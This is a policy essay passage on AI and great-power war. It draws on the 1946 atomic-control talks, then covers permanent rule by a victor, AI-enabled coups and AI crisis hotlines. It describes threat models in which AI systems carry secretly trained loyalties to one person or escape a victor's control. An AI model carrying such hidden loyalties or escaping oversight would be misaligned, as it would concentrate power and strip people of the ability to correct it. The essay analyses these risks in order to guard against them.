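New rules have often followed wars. The Geneva Protocol came seven years after the First World War, and the present Geneva Conventions on prisoners and civilians came four years after the Second. In both cases, the major powers all had roughly the same things to give up, whereas only the United States had the atomic bomb when governments tried and failed to control it in 1946.

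Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed to the talks, presented the American plan to the UN on 14 June 1946. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to reactors, and inspect the rest. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, with controls to follow.

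Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and hand over its uranium while the United States still had bombs and could put off the final stage. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its roughly nine bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own, which it was. This was a commitment problem, since neither government could make its concession first and trust the other to follow through. The United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, during the talks.

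The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council never put it into effect, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Historians disagree about whether any version would have satisfied Stalin, who had ordered an all-out bomb programme more than a year before the vote. Even if he had agreed, the Americans would still have known how to make a bomb.

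A country that came out of a war with the only advanced AI would have trouble proving it had given it up. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive, so no inspector could confirm that every copy was gone. Chips are a better thing to control, as uranium was for nuclear weapons, because a stolen or hidden model is of limited use without large data centres to run it.

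The order of concessions might also be easier to agree on. Nine bombs are hard to give up in small steps, but a country with millions of chips could place a few per cent at a time under joint control while its rival opened a few per cent of its sites to inspection. Neither would gain much by cheating at any one step. This would not hold if the leader's remaining chips were enough to give it a decisive strategic advantage, because the last steps would then matter more than all the others together.

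The outcome of the war would affect which agreements were possible. A stalemate in which both sides still had working AI programmes would look more like the situation that produced the Geneva Protocol. After an outright defeat, the loser might have to accept almost any inspection. Iraq had to in 1991, while the countries that defeated it faced no such inspections. UN inspectors went on to destroy much of Iraq's chemical arsenal, though Iraq hid its biological weapons programme from them until 1995.

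### A victor that nobody can remove

The winner of a great-power war might be able to use advanced AI to make its rule permanent. Using a 2022 model, Clare estimated the chance of this at 1 in 10,000 if such a war occurred. History supports a low estimate, since no empire has ruled the whole world, and those that came closest lost control when rulers died, heirs quarrelled, armies changed sides or foreign rivals grew stronger.

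Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI could remove most of these causes of decline. AI systems could preserve a ruler's goals exactly and carry them out after the ruler's death. Copies in many places would survive any single disaster, and none of them would tire or defect. They conclude that institutions built this way could last for millions of years if undisturbed from outside. They assume that the ruler has solved alignment. If not, the victor would lose control of the AI systems, and that outcome might be just as permanent.

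Breaking the outcome into steps makes the two positions easier to compare. One side must have AI far ahead of anyone else's, win the war outright, extend its power over every other country, and keep that power. If each step has a 10% chance of happening if the previous steps have happened, the overall chance is 1 in 10,000, the same as Clare's figure. Chances of 50%, 20%, 20% and 10% give 1 in 500, twenty times higher. These numbers are invented, but they show that someone can reach a much higher estimate without thinking any step is likely.

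Clare's figure covers all great-power wars, including ones fought without advanced AI, so it is probably too low for a war that overlaps with the building of AGI. How much too low depends mainly on whether AI could disarm a nuclear power. If Fearon is right that even a very capable AI could not, outright victory and rule over everyone else both remain improbable, and most wars would end in a bargain. Someone who doubts Fearon has little reason to keep the estimate as low as 1 in 500.

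Power could also become concentrated within the winning country. In August 1991 hardliners tried to seize power in the Soviet Union and failed, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a leader with advanced AI might no longer need such troops. It describes three routes to a coup: AI systems built to be openly loyal to one person, systems with loyalties that someone has secretly trained into them, and a small group's exclusive access to the most capable systems.

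War makes each route easier. A government could merge the companies, classify the work and use emergency powers to override objections, for reasons that seemed sensible at the time. Even a democracy that defeated an autocracy could find that a few officials now controlled its army, its intelligence services and its best AI. In the Second World War, Congress set many of President Franklin Roosevelt's powers to expire no later than six months after the war ended. A law that set up a wartime AI project could include a similar end date and require auditors from outside the project to check its models for hidden loyalties before the armed forces used them.

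### What to agree before a war

Of the possible measures, an incident line is the closest to already existing. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to help it. The hotline worked because both governments wanted to stay out of the war.

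Governments might have to use the AI channel for harder messages. The Straits Times reports that Christopher LaRoche, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gave the example of AI agents breaking into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He found it unclear how one government would assure the other that the break-in was not a deliberate attack. In the same article, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the agreement would define an incident and who would be at each end of the line.

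Fighting would make such a message much less believable. Suppose in peacetime China sees a 20% chance that an American AI intrusion is accidental. It expects Washington to report 90% of accidents and to call 10% of deliberate attacks accidents. A report would then raise China's estimate to 69%. In a war, China might start at 5% and expect Washington to call half of its deliberate attacks accidents. The same report would then raise the estimate only to 9%.

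The message would have to contain something an attacker would not reveal, such as the agents' access keys, the list of systems they had entered, and a way to shut them out. Hugging Face and OpenAI worked out what had happened in July by comparing this kind of evidence. In wartime, the country making the report would reveal some of its methods to the enemy, and its intelligence services would object. Officials could agree in advance on what a report must contain and practise exchanging one. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise want Washington and Beijing to talk regularly before the first emergency. Officials could also name a neutral country to pass on messages if either side stopped answering, as Switzerland has done for many governments without diplomatic relations.

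A rule against AI control of nuclear launch could hold even though neither government could check whether the other was keeping it, because most leaders don't want to give up that decision. Keeping the rule also lowers a government's risk of launching because of a software error, even if its enemy has broken the rule. A government has more reason to automate launch if it expects a surprise strike to kill its leaders before they can respond. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could send launch orders if that happened, though it reportedly left the last step to a few officers in a bunker. Full automation would be more tempting in a war in which one side was trying to kill the other's commanders.

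The present wording also doesn't address false warnings from AI systems that advise leaders. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments first define which decisions humans must make. For nuclear weapons, the two governments could agree that people must confirm any AI warning with a separate sensor before acting on it, and that no AI system can send or alter a launch order. Each government could adopt both rules on its own in peacetime and train its officers to follow them.
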